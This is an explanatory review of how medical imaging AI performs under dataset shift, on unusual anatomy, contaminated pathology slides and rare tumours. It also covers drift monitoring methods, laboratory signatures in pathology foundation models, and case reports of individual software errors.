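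Even with a threshold set specifically for Philips machines, the software missed nearly a quarter of the cancers imaged on them. Blum and colleagues suspect that it was trained on too few Philips images. An executive of the software's manufacturer told them that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Differences in image processing could also be responsible. The Philips results are based on 35 cancers, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity at the general threshold is 48% to 81%. Blum and colleagues also chose and tested the thresholds on the same examinations, which tends to make the thresholds look better than they are.

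*Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) found even larger effects in Sweden. The researchers set the thresholds of three AI systems on images from one manufacturer's machines and applied them to images from another's. Thresholds set on Philips images reduced cancer detection on GE images by 13% to 33%. Thresholds set on GE images raised detection on Philips images by 11% to 33%, but increased the false positive rate by 63% to 442%. All three systems were more accurate on Philips images than on GE images, whereas ProFound AI did worst on Philips images. A hospital therefore has to test the combination of software and machine it uses.

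A threshold may not stay right for long. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a British regional programme in which the vendor's threshold gave a recall rate of 48.3%. Local calibration reduced this to 13.0%, but a software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled it. In a retrospective study of 115,973 British mammograms, Google's mammography system had a higher sensitivity than the first human reader (54.1% against 43.7%). But according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a later trial at 12 sites revealed a dataset shift, and the threshold needed recalibration.

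### How drift monitoring works

A hospital could detect such changes by tracking the software's errors, but that requires the correct diagnosis for each scan, which may take months to emerge. Drift monitoring tracks changes in the images or in the software's outputs instead, so it needs no diagnoses.

1. The hospital chooses a reference period in which the software worked acceptably.
2. A program converts each scan into a list of numbers. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, combined 512 numbers from a network that compresses chest X-rays with a classifier's scores for 14 findings.
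3. The program compares recent scans with the reference scans. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

   MMD² = ‖(1/m) Σ φ(xᵢ) − (1/n) Σ φ(yⱼ)‖²,

   where x₁ to xₘ are the reference scans and y₁ to yₙ the recent ones. The function φ transforms each list of numbers so that the two averages also reflect differences in spread and shape. Identical distributions have an MMD of zero.
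4. The program raises an alarm if the distance is larger than chance would explain. To judge this, it mixes the two sets, splits them at random many times and recalculates the distance. An alarm typically means that fewer than 5% of the random splits gave a distance as large as the real one.

Kore and colleagues applied this method to 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. After COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, more patients had hazy patches in both lungs, which had been uncommon. The monitor detected the change after a delay, while the classifier's average AUC barely changed. COVID-19 was not one of the classifier's 14 findings, so the stable AUC could not show whether the software was useful for the new disease.

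The monitor's sensitivity varied in ways that Kore and colleagues could not explain. In simulated changes with 4,000 X-rays in each set, it responded when images of adults aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the recent images, but images of patients over 65 had to replace 30%. When they added images of male patients, it responded at 40% replacement with 4,000 images in each set, but never responded with 500. A small hospital may need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays.

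Other tests have used more drastic changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulated a department that takes 100 images a day for 60 days, and detected a switch from adults' to children's chest X-rays and from one source of X-rays to another. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) compared separate monitors for each hospital with one central monitor, where pooling can hide a change that affects only one hospital. The separate monitors improved the F1 score, which combines the share of real shifts detected with the share of alarms that were correct, by 1.4% to 10.3%.

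After an alarm, someone has to find out what changed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) presents a method that identifies whether disease prevalence, the images or both have changed. The method worked on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. This is useful because a change in prevalence alone can be corrected with simple mathematics.

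A monitor can raise an alarm even when the software's accuracy has not changed. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal numbers of two chest X-ray classifiers in directions that the final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six of these tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. When they altered the X-rays themselves, for instance by blurring or rotating them, the monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of tests and the monitor of the outputs in 52%.

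The monitor that tracked output probabilities best predicted how much less accurate those probabilities would become, while the one that tracked internal numbers best predicted losses in AUC. Both classifiers missed the quality standard Badea and colleagues had set in advance, but two better models gave the same result in the harmless tests.

### One patient among thousands

Drift monitoring can rarely detect an individual atypical patient. MMD averages over recent scans, so one person with situs inversus among 4,000 X-rays contributes only 0.025% of an average, and most sets of that size would contain nobody with the condition. The smallest change that Kore and colleagues simulated involved 200 of 4,000 images. Even COVID-19 was detected too late to help the first patients, whose scans were already atypical. Flagging single scans requires other methods, such as the one that Fang, Johnston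 and colleagues (2025) developed for brain haemorrhages in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*.

Shift studies give a reason to worry about atypical patients. They show that a score can depend on features unrelated to disease, and that an unfamiliar machine can lower a visible cancer's score below the threshold. Unfamiliar anatomy could plausibly do the same. But the size of a new machine's effect does not predict how much an atypical patient's score will change. A new machine changes every image in a similar way, so a hospital can measure the effect on thousands of scans and adjust the threshold. It cannot make such an adjustment for one horseshoe kidney, and an unusual tumour may be hard to recognise on any machine.

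A good external result is also weak evidence that a model can handle atypical patients, because most patients at the second hospital are typical too. All three systems in the Swedish study performed worst on extremely dense breasts, but only about 3% of the women in its screening cohort had them, and removing these women did not significantly change the overall AUC. External testing is more informative at a hospital with many atypical patients. For example, a test at a children's hospital directly measures how well a model trained on adults performs on children's scans.

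### Wider training data and local tuning

Training on more hospitals should make a model less dependent on patterns specific to any one of them. Zech and colleagues' combined model had the highest AUC in Indiana, 0.815 compared with 0.725 and 0.756, although with so few cases of pneumonia the difference could be due to chance. But ProFound AI still did poorly on Philips machines, even though its developers used about 6 million images from over 100 sites.

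A larger collection contains more examples of anatomical variants. Six million chest X-rays from different people would include about 600 with situs inversus, perhaps enough for a model to learn the condition. But their share of the collection would be no larger than in a smaller collection, so the developers might still have to give them extra weight.

Local tuning has produced clearer gains for typical patients. With a separate threshold for each machine, ProFound AI flagged 12.7% of the Swiss mammograms instead of 18.6%, while its sensitivity changed little (85.4% compared with 83.8%). But the tuning data have to include the less common patients. When Schurz and colleagues excluded women with extremely dense breasts from the data used to set thresholds, then applied those thresholds to everyone, the false positive rate rose by 27% to 35%.

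In a more elaborate kind of tuning, Hahlbohm and colleagues used 60% of the Dresden patients to fit a simple statistical model that combined several of the clot detector's outputs, then tested it on the rest. The AUC for identifying patients with only subsegmental clots rose from 0.48 to 0.69. The new model relied on the patient's age and the detector's score for central clots, so the improvement does not mean that the detector got better at detecting small clots.

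Synthetic images could in principle supply the missing rare cases. Cooke and colleagues retrained on edited X-rays, which worked fairly well, but their edits added diseases rather than anatomical variants. An image generator would have few real examples of those variants to learn from.

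## Unusual tissue and rare tumours in pathology models

Before a pathology model receives an image, a laboratory cuts the tissue into thin sections, stains them, usually pink and purple, and scans them. Each laboratory does this a little differently, so slides vary between hospitals, as mammograms vary between machines. The diagnosis may also depend on a tiny part of the slide.

### From tiles to a diagnosis

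Most slide models work in four steps.

1. A program discards the blank glass and cuts the tissue into square tiles, often 224 or 256 pixels wide.
2. A network called an encoder converts each tile into a vector, a list of perhaps 1,000 or 2,000 numbers that summarises its appearance. Many pathology foundation models are encoders, which developers have trained on up to millions of slides without diagnoses.
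3. The model pools the vectors x₁ to x_K into a single vector for the slide,

   z = Σ αᵢxᵢ,

   where the weights αᵢ add up to 1. A plain average gives every tile the same weight. In attention pooling, a small network scores each tile, and tiles with high scores get more weight.
4. A classifier converts z into a diagnosis.

Training requires only a diagnosis for each slide, so nobody has to outline the tumour. But the attention network has to learn which tiles matter from those diagnoses alone, and it has few examples of rare patterns.

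Suppose a slide has 10,000 tiles and a tumour occupies 20 of them. In a plain average, the tumour contributes 0.2% of the pooled vector. If attention gives each tumour tile 500 times the weight of an ordinary tile, the tumour contributes half. If the tumour has an unusual form and its tiles get only 5 times the ordinary weight, it contributes 1%. The classifier may then classify the slide as healthy even though the encoder captured the tumour well.

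Developers often save computing time by training on a random sample of tiles. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, used up to 500 per slide. A sample of 500 from the slide above would have a 36% chance of containing no tumour tile, in which case the model would learn from healthy tissue labelled as cancer. This is a bigger problem for a small deposit in a lymph node than for the large tumours that Chai and colleagues studied.

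A developer can reduce dilution by pooling only the highest-scoring tiles. The drawback is that a few misleading tiles can then determine the diagnosis.

### Another patient's tissue

A dirty instrument or water bath can transfer a fragment of one patient's tissue to another patient's slide. Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues (2023), in *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models*, cite surveys that found such fragments, with an average size of 1 mm², on up to 3% of slides. Of these fragments, 0.4% carried a high risk of causing a misdiagnosis. A laboratory that produces a million slides a year could expect up to 30,000 contaminated slides, with up to 120 carrying that high risk. Pathologists learn early in their training to recognise and ignore stray tissue. Of 276 legal cases over misdiagnosis in one review, only one involved a stray fragment.

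Irmakci and colleagues trained three models on placentas and one on prostate biopsies, then added random tiles from slides of other tissues to the test slides. The patient's own tiles stayed in place, so the models still had all the information needed for the right answer.

| Task | Tissue added per 100 of the patient's tiles | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect diseased arteries in placental membranes | 1 tile of prostate | Balanced accuracy 74% | 69% |
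| Estimate the length of the pregnancy | 30 tiles of bladder | Average error 1.7 weeks | 6.9 weeks |
| Classify placental lesions | 20 tiles of blood | 4 slides wrongly classified as clots | 26.5 on average |
| Detect prostate cancer | 10 tiles of bladder | 20 false alarms on 314 slides | 51 |

The type of error depended on the added tissue. In the test for diseased arteries, small bowel caused false alarms, while blood and prostate caused misses. Attention worsened the errors because it often gave foreign tiles more weight than the patient's own. The model that estimated the length of pregnancy gave the average prostate tile twice as much weight as the average placenta tile. Standard training contains almost no foreign tissue, so the attention network does not learn to give such tiles a low score.

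In a deliberately severe test, Irmakci and colleagues took the ten bladder tiles that the prostate model weighted most heavily and added them to every biopsy without cancer. The model then flagged 97% of those biopsies. However, the bladder slide came from a low-grade tumour, so the model may have recognised real tumour features in the wrong organ. The study used only one slide of each tissue, and its encoders were trained on everyday photographs. The results show that these models were vulnerable, but not how often a current product would make such an error.

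Some foreign tissue gets onto slides through routine practice. A biopsy needle that passes through the rectum can pick up bowel tissue, and some hospitals put umbilical cord on the same slide as the placental membranes. A model trained on slides from a hospital that keeps them apart would not have been trained on the combination. In an earlier test of a pancreatic cancer model, cited by Irmakci and colleagues, the only false alarm among 34 slides came from stomach tissue that the needle had collected on its way to the pancreas.

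Irmakci and colleagues doubt that a second model could filter out foreign tissue. The filter would have to recognise every tissue in the body, healthy or diseased, and keep rare forms of the disease in question, which may look as unfamiliar as a stray fragment of foreign tissue.

### Prostate cancers that look benign, and benign tissue that looks like cancer

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) tested a prostate cancer model on 179 biopsies that pathologists tend to find difficult. Some contained rare cancers, and others harmless tissue that resembles cancer. The model had been trained on biopsies from a Swedish screening trial, which included few or no examples of these patterns.

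| Tissue | Biopsies | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign** | | |
| Adenosis: crowded small glands | 36 | 16 |
| Atrophy: shrunken glands | 37 | 9 |
| Basal cell hyperplasia: extra cells around the glands | 21 | 1 |
| Cowper's glands: normal glands beside the urethra | 6 | 5 |
| Other benign patterns | 8 | 3 |
| **Cancer** | | |
| Pseudohyperplastic: resembles benign enlargement | 41 | 4 |
| Foamy gland: pale, bubbly cells | 13 | 0 |
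| Resembles atrophy | 11 | 3 |
| Other rare cancers | 6 | 3 |

The model made 44 errors (25%) on unusual tissue, compared with 14 (2%) on 794 ordinary biopsies. The false alarm rate rose from 1% to 31%, and the share of cancers missed rose from 3% to 14%. Most of the errors on unusual tissue were false alarms, whereas misses were more common on ordinary biopsies. Cowper's glands are normal anatomy, like the growth plates that fracture detectors mark in children, but they rarely appear in a prostate biopsy.

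The model made few errors on some cancers with a rare appearance. It recognised all 13 foamy gland cancers and 37 of the 41 pseudohyperplastic ones, although pathologists can mistake both for benign glands. Perhaps, at the scale of a tile, these cancers still looked enough like ordinary prostate cancer for the model to recognise them. Several of the other groups contain only a few biopsies, so their error rates are very uncertain.

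Surgery alters tissue too. *Generalizability of a biopsy-trained artificial intelligence algorithm to TURP and HoLEP specimens* examined a model developed for needle biopsies on tissue from two operations that relieve a blocked urinary tract, one of which uses a laser. <br>

In the same evaluation, false alarms were common in heat-damaged tissue, crowded glands, adenosis-like growths and basal cell hyperplasia. The model missed only two cancers, both small and low-grade.

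### Rare tumours that models classify well

Training data can include many examples of a tumour that is rare in the population. Sarcomas, cancers of bone and soft tissue, are uncommon and varied, and many harmless growths resemble them. Chai and colleagues collected about 100 cases of each of 14 sarcomas and similar-looking tumours from the archives of a specialist hospital in London, and used about 60 of each for training. They compared six foundation models with ResNet50, an older type of network without such broad training on pathology slides. One test set came from the hospital's laboratory, and the other contained 813 slides stained at 74 institutions.

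| | Average accuracy across 14 diagnoses, one laboratory | Average accuracy, 74 institutions |
|---|---|---|
| TITAN | 93% | 87% |
| Virchow | 92% | 86% |
| UNI-v2 | 94% | 84% |
| PRISM | 88% | 81% |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91% | 74% |
| Path Foundation | 91% | 74% |
| ResNet50 | 82% | 47% |

Random guessing among 14 diagnoses would be right about 7% of the time, so even the lower figures are impressive for models trained on so few slides. But accuracy varied widely between tumours. Several models did badly on other laboratories' slides of nodular fasciitis, a harmless growth that can look like a sarcoma, or intramuscular myxoma, a benign tumour within muscle.

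Adding 121 slides from the multi-institution collection to the training data significantly improved UNI-v2, CONCH-v1.5, Path Foundation and ResNet50. The changes for TITAN, Virchow and PRISM were not statistically significant. 121 slides is a realistic number for a hospital that wants to adapt a model to its own slides.

However, every test slide showed one of the 14 diagnoses, and a patient with any other type of tumour would still get one of those 14 labels. A model that only detects cancer avoids this problem because it does not have to name the type. *The role of artificial intelligence-based foundation models and “copilots” in cancer pathology* reports that a detector built on Virchow reached an AUC of 0.95 on 6,142 specimens covering nine common and seven rare cancers. That AUC combines all the cancers, so it could hide a weak result on one of the rare ones.

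Training on many kinds of tissue may explain part of this success. In *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology*, models trained on more kinds of tissue tended to do better on tasks that depend on tissue appearance (a correlation of 0.74). Most of the correlations for other tasks were not significant.

Another approach leaves the diagnosis to the pathologist. *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (2026) describes a tool for searching a department's archive. The pathologist marks a region of a slide, and the tool retrieves past cases with similar vectors, along with their diagnoses. It needs no further training, and a single earlier case of a rare tumour could be enough to suggest the right diagnosis. However, the archive must contain such a case, and the vectors must reflect the disease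 more than the laboratory that prepared the slide.

### Laboratory signatures

The second condition often fails. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten foundation models on 2,000 tiles from five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each tile, they found the 50 tiles with the most similar vectors and calculated a robustness index:

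R = neighbours with the same type of cancer ÷ neighbours from the same centre.

An index below 1 means that a tile's neighbours share its centre more often than its cancer type. Virchow2 scored 1.2, and the other nine models scored below 1. Phikon-v2 had one of the lowest scores (0.74) and was less robust than the original Phikon (0.84). A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's vectors identified the centre of 99% of the tiles and the cancer type of 83%. Part of that difference may arise because some tiles contain too little information to identify the cancer, whereas staining affects every tile.

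The signatures also contributed to errors. When a classifier based on Phikon-v2 chose the wrong cancer, the closest tiles that led to the error came from the same centre as the test tile more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 20 models, 28 types of tissue or disease and 34 centres. None of the models was fully robust. BIFOLD, a Berlin institute involved in the research, reports that classifiers could identify the hospital from the models' vectors with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue. Larger models trained on more varied data did better, as did models trained on both images and text.

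A laboratory signature is most harmful when it predicts the diagnosis in the training data. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of that association while keeping the number of training slides constant. The training sets ranged from having the same mix of diagnoses at both hospitals in a dataset to having each diagnosis come from only one hospital. The test slides always had a balanced mix. Across six foundation models and four datasets, accuracy fell as the association grew stronger, although CONCH and KEEP, both trained on images and text, lost little accuracy on one of the breast cancer datasets. The signature therefore remained after pooling and affected the diagnosis of the whole slide.

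Rare tumours are especially prone to this problem because so many of the example slides come from specialist hospitals. Suppose one hospital provides 75% of the training slides for a rare sarcoma and 10% of the slides for everything else. Its staining alone multiplies the odds of the sarcoma by 7.5, while staining from any other laboratory multiplies them by 0.28. A patient whose sarcoma turns up at an ordinary hospital therefore has lower odds of a correct diagnosis before the model takes the tumour into account. None of these studies measured that effect in rare tumours, but it follows from the way a model would learn such an association.

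### Reducing the effect of the laboratory

Carretero and colleagues tried correcting the vectors afterwards with ComBat, a statistical method that estimates and removes differences between centres. This raised their combined measure of accuracy and robustness in 14 of 48 comparisons and lowered it in 34, perhaps because ComBat also removed useful information about the disease.

Retraining the encoder looks more promising. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten foundation models to make their vectors less sensitive to scanners and staining. The models' average score on a later version of the robustness index, which has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's vectors for lymph node tiles grouped by hospital, regardless of whether the tiles contained cancer. Afterwards they grouped largely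 by the presence of cancer, even though the fine-tuning had used no slides from those hospitals.

The models' average score on 63 slide-level tasks also rose slightly, from 54.9 to 56.6. The original Phikon still reached only 0.63 on the robustness index, so the method does not make every model robust. The researchers work for Waiv, a company that develops such models. Their benchmarks do not include separate results for unusual tissue.

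Developers can also change how they train the classifier without changing the encoder. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) added a training penalty for sensitivity to technical differences and tested it on 27,042 slide images from 6,155 patients. Robustness and accuracy both improved across models built on eight encoders.

Some models already work well on slides from new laboratories. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* describes a model that outlines tumours in several types of cancer. Its Dice score, which measures the overlap between its outline and the reference outline, stayed between 82.9% and 84.6% on five scanners, and above 83% in four outside collections. The result shows that sensitivity to the scanner is avoidable, although outlining a tumour is a different task from naming a rare one.

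A task-specific model can be more stable than a foundation model. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) compared GleasonAI, a task-specific model, with two foundation models on archived prostate samples. The foundation models usually detected more cancers but raised more false alarms, and GleasonAI's performance varied less with the age of the samples.

### When the reference diagnosis may be wrong

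Researchers who test mammography software can compare its marks with biopsy results. In pathology, the biopsy is the model's input, and the reference standard is usually a pathologist's opinion of the same slide. This works well for typical cancers, because specialists seldom disagree about them. For an unusual cancer, the reference may be no more certain than the model's answer. If a pathologist and a model both mistake a rare cancer for adenosis, researchers will score the model as correct, but if only the model identifies the cancer, they will score its answer as a false alarm.

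In the study by Olsson and colleagues, the grading of the 179 difficult biopsies depended largely on one experienced specialist, Lars Egevad. Using one person kept the grading consistent but could not reveal his errors. A panel helps to catch such errors, though its members can share a misconception.

Extra tests can provide evidence the model did not have. Immunohistochemistry uses antibodies to stain a chosen protein. Benign prostate glands normally have an outer layer of basal cells that cancerous glands lack, so staining those cells helps distinguish cancer from its mimics. Molecular tests can detect the gene fusions typical of certain sarcomas, such as Ewing sarcoma. Chai and colleagues had at least three specialists review each case and established the diagnosis using both kinds of test and clinical information. Their accuracy figures for rare tumours are therefore more reliable than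 figures based on one person's reading.

In routine practice, a pathologist orders these tests only after noticing something doubtful. A rare cancer that looks convincingly benign may therefore never be tested, and a later study that relies on the archived diagnosis will repeat the error.

Laboratories hope to save money by using AI to skip extra stains on biopsies that a model classifies as clear. *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* examined this use. Before the researchers adjusted the model's standard threshold to favour sensitivity, it missed three high-grade cancers with atypical features at one hospital. Crushed and folded tissue partly hid the tumours. In all three cases, the original pathologists had ordered stains for basal cells and for PSA, a protein made by the prostate, to confirm where the cancer came from.

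## Case reports of single errors

The three missed prostate cancers were found because pathologists had already ordered extra stains. Case reports usually begin with a similar discovery, when doctors notice that software was wrong about one patient. The doctors then publish an account of the scan, the software's output and what happened next. Error reviews cover far more scans but rarely follow a patient's care.

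### Alarms after surgery

An 81-year-old man received a permanent pacemaker on the left side of his chest. The procedure went smoothly, but on the routine X-ray afterwards, software marked a pneumothorax at the top of his right lung. His doctors disagreed, but as a precaution they ordered more imaging and reassessed him. They found no pneumothorax. Fulvio Cacciapuoti of Antonio Cardarelli Hospital in Italy and colleagues published the case in *Emergency Radiology*, and RT Medical, a medical imaging vendor, summarised it in August 2026.

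The doctors had reason to doubt the mark because it was on the opposite side from where the pacemaker's leads were inserted. To insert the leads, a doctor puts a needle into a vein beneath the collarbone and can accidentally puncture the lining of the lung. This causes a pneumothorax on the same side as the needle in about 1% to 2% of patients.

The chance that a mark is correct depends heavily on which lung it is on. Suppose the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97% for each lung, so that a mark multiplies the odds of pneumothorax by 30. If the chance of pneumothorax before the X-ray is 1% in the left lung and 0.05% in the right, a mark raises it to about 23% on the left but only about 1.5% on the right. Software that receives only the X-ray cannot make this distinction because it has no information about where the needle went.

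A pacemaker lead can cause a pneumothorax on the right, although RT Medical writes that one there would have had no obvious mechanism. Hegwood and colleagues describe a patient whose lead pierced the right atrium, one of the heart's upper chambers, and entered the space around the opposite lung. In the first of the earlier cases they list, from 1999, a 79-year-old woman became short of breath four hours after the procedure and needed a chest drain and a replacement lead.

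The Italian doctors were therefore right to check. Even if the chance of a pneumothorax is only 1.5%, another X-ray is worthwhile if missing a pneumothorax does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary X-ray. RT Medical recommends that future software take account of recent procedures and which side they were on. That would prevent some false alarms, but software that gave too much weight to the side could miss a perforation like the one in 1999.

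The missing history gave the doctors reason to doubt the mark, but it does not explain why the software made it. RT Medical lists skin folds, the edge of the shoulder blade and air pockets caused by emphysema among the things that can look like a pneumothorax. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (2025) adds rib edges, the border of the heart and gas in the stomach. RT Medical does not identify which of these, if any, misled the software.

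Brain surgery can cause similar false alarms. *False Positives in Artificial Intelligence Prioritization Software for Intracranial Hemorrhage Identification* (Cardoso, Adly and colleagues, 2023) describes two patients in Miami who had CT scans after surgery, which an Aidoc triage product flagged for acute bleeding.

The first patient was a 69-year-old man whose pituitary tumour had damaged his field of vision. Surgeons removed the tumour through his nose, and the software marked a dense area where they had operated. A radiologist recognised this as packing material and some blood left by the operation, with no active bleeding. The radiologist also saw possible small haemorrhages in the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, but the software had not marked these. A study that recorded only whether each flagged scan contained a haemorrhage might have counted this alert as correct.

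The second patient was an 18-year-old man with an aggressive brainstem tumour and a shunt to drain excess fluid. The software marked a dense area in the brainstem as a haemorrhage. A radiologist thought it was probably tightly packed tumour cells, and a follow-up MRI confirmed this. Cardoso and colleagues present the MRI as an unnecessary scan caused by the false alarm, but it may have been useful anyway, since his doctors already suspected that the tumour was growing. The report includes no further follow-up of either patient.

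### Disease elsewhere on the scan

A mark can also draw attention to the wrong place. In one woman's screening mammogram, software marked a change left by old surgery, and doctors later found cancer in her other breast. Her case illustrates *AI to Reduce the Interval Cancer Rate of Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2025 paper in *Radiology* by Manisha Bahl and colleagues. The study, which RSNA summarised, found that an algorithm correctly located about a third of interval cancers.

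HealthDay's *AI Correctly Localized Almost One Third of Interval Cancers* (2025) explains that Bahl and colleagues ran the algorithm afterwards, on the last screening examination before each diagnosis. The algorithm gave every lesion it marked a score from 0 to 100. Because it was run afterwards, its mark on the old surgical change had no effect on the woman's care. If a radiologist had seen the mark during screening, the best outcome might have been extra tests on the healthy breast.

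The software would probably have helped in another case from the same study. A radiologist read a 41-year-old woman's examination as negative, and doctors diagnosed an aggressive cancer 10 months later. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Reducing the Interval Breast Cancer Rate of Screening DBT*, the algorithm had marked a suspicious lesion in her left breast.

Marks in the wrong place are fairly common. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, software marked the right place for 16 of 46 interval cancers and the wrong place for 11. Counting every raised score as a detection would have given 27 detected cancers instead of 16. Ambinder and colleagues found that false alarms roughly doubled after breast surgery. They suggest that developers include more women who have had this surgery in their training data or have the software compare each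 mammogram with earlier ones.

Software can also correctly rule out the disease it checks for when the patient has a different one. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI tools will speed up emergency diagnosis, but must be tested* describes a case presented at a European radiology congress in 2026. A 41-year-old patient had chest pain for three days. The software found no blood clot in the lungs but missed a blockage in a coronary artery, which supplies blood to the heart. A detector trained only on lung clots would not be expected to find that blockage.

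### A cancer missed without software

Sicular, Alpaslan and colleagues (2022), in *Reevaluation of missed lung cancer with artificial intelligence*, describe a case in which a human made the first error. A 46-year-old man came to an emergency department at 2 a.m. with chest pain. He had smoked very little, the equivalent of a pack a day for nine months. His physical examination and laboratory tests were normal, the radiology report on his chest X-ray mentioned no lung abnormality, and the hospital sent him home.

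He returned four months later with a cough, worsening chest pain and shortness of breath. A second X-ray showed a growing mass near the root of the left lung. A CT scan that evening and then a biopsy confirmed lung cancer. Surgeons removed a lung, and he had chemotherapy and radiation, but he died of complications from the cancer within a year of the CT scan.

Sicular and colleagues then ran Chest-CAD, an FDA-cleared detector, on the first X-ray. It marked more than one suspicious region, including the one that contained the cancer. They argue that the software could have prompted the radiologist to look again. Normal structures at the root of the lung vary so much between people that a tumour there can look like an anatomical variant. The radiologist had no earlier X-ray for comparison, and radiologists make more errors at night. The man was also too young for lung cancer screening in the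 United States, which starts at 50.

They also suggest that the radiologist may have relaxed because lung cancer was so unlikely in a 46-year-old who had hardly smoked. Chest-CAD analysed only the X-ray, so his smoking history could not make it less likely to mark a suspicious area. The lack of history, a disadvantage in the pacemaker case, may have helped here. However, a radiologist who saw the mark would still have known the man's age and history, and might have dismissed it by the same reasoning that helped the Italian doctors.

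The argument has other weaknesses. Sicular and colleagues ran the software on an X-ray that they already knew showed cancer. A detector that marks many X-rays will inevitably mark some missed cancers, and one case doesn't show how many false alarms a radiologist would have to check to find each one. In the Sheffield study of a different product, the great majority of marked X-rays were false alarms. It is also uncertain whether the man would have survived if doctors had found the cancer four months earlier. All seven authors worked for and held shares in Imagen Technologies, which makes Chest-CAD and funded the research. Sicular and colleagues acknowledge that broader studies are needed.

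The next case gives somewhat better evidence because the software's output came before doctors knew the answer. *When the Diaphragm Deceives* (Miravent, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with fluid between the lung and the diaphragm, which can look like a raised diaphragm on an X-ray. Lunit's chest X-ray product flagged the fluid, and an ultrasound scan confirmed it. The ultrasound was a fair test because it could have shown that the software was wrong. No radiologist read the X-ray. Miravent and colleagues write that general practitioners often staff small emergency departments far from a central hospital, where no radiologist is on site.

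### From one patient to a rate

One well-documented case proves that a product can make a certain error. It can also show the error's consequences, such as the young man's MRI, which a table of sensitivities would not include. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation in lung cancer* (2025) notes that large studies often don't show the software's output on patients' images, and that the Royal College of Radiologists has called for more real examples.

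A case report's explanation of an error is less certain. Cardoso and colleagues include maps of the image features that the Aidoc product used. These maps show where the product found a suspected bleed, but not why packing material resembled one. A researcher could test an explanation by digitally removing the packing and running the software again, but none of these reports describes such a test.

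A case report also cannot show how often an error occurs. One false alarm after a pacemaker procedure could reflect an error rate of 1 in 20 or 1 in 20,000. Larger studies can show whether a case is typical. Of the 101 false alarms in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (2026), 16 came from dense masses like the young man's tumour and 14 from miscellaneous causes, including surgical material. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2025), tumours caused 7 of the 46 false alarms. Calcium deposits and thickened membranes around the brain, which make less interesting case reports, caused more of the false alarms in these studies.

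Even a group's share of the false alarms doesn't show whether its false alarm rate is high, because the rate also depends on how many people without a bleed were scanned in that group. Cardoso and colleagues cite research in which patients who had undergone surgery accounted for up to 24% of false alarms. At 24%, their false alarm rate would be 2.8 times everyone else's if they made up 10% of the people scanned who had no bleed, but less than half everyone else's if they made up 40%.

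A single case also doesn't show whether the error is specific to one product. *RAPID CTA versus JLK LVO for large vessel occlusion detection* (2026) compared two products that look for blocked arteries in the brain. Each missed nine blockages, including six that both missed. Both also wrongly reported a blockage in a 63-year-old man who had a small bleed around the brain, so using one product to check the other would not have caught the error. Clot-dissolving drugs, a common treatment for a blocked artery, can make a bleed worse.

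### Which errors reach a journal

An error appears in a journal only if someone notices it and then decides to write about it:

expected reports = errors × chance of noticing × chance of writing up a noticed error.

A false alarm is easy to notice because the radiologist can look at the marked area and disagree. The radiologist can also notice a miss by finding disease that the software missed. But if both the software and the radiologist miss the disease, someone will discover the error only if the disease appears later and a doctor reviews the old scan and the software's output.

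Suppose that software raises 1,000 false alarms and misses 1,000 abnormalities that radiologists also miss. If doctors notice 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the shared misses, and write up 1 in 500 of the errors they notice, journals would receive about 1.8 reports of false alarms and 0.1 of shared misses, a ratio of 18 to 1, even though the two errors were equally common. These numbers are invented, but they show why the number of published cases is a poor guide to which errors matter most.

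The way researchers search for cases can have the same effect. *Clinical Implementation of an Artificial Intelligence Tool* describes three patients with COVID-19 in whom software on a portable X-ray machine had detected a possible pneumothorax. The researchers found them by searching saved cases, which could not reveal a pneumothorax the software had missed. Examples in larger studies are selective too. RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI* shows chest X-rays from six patients, all misread by software but classified correctly in the radiologists' reports.

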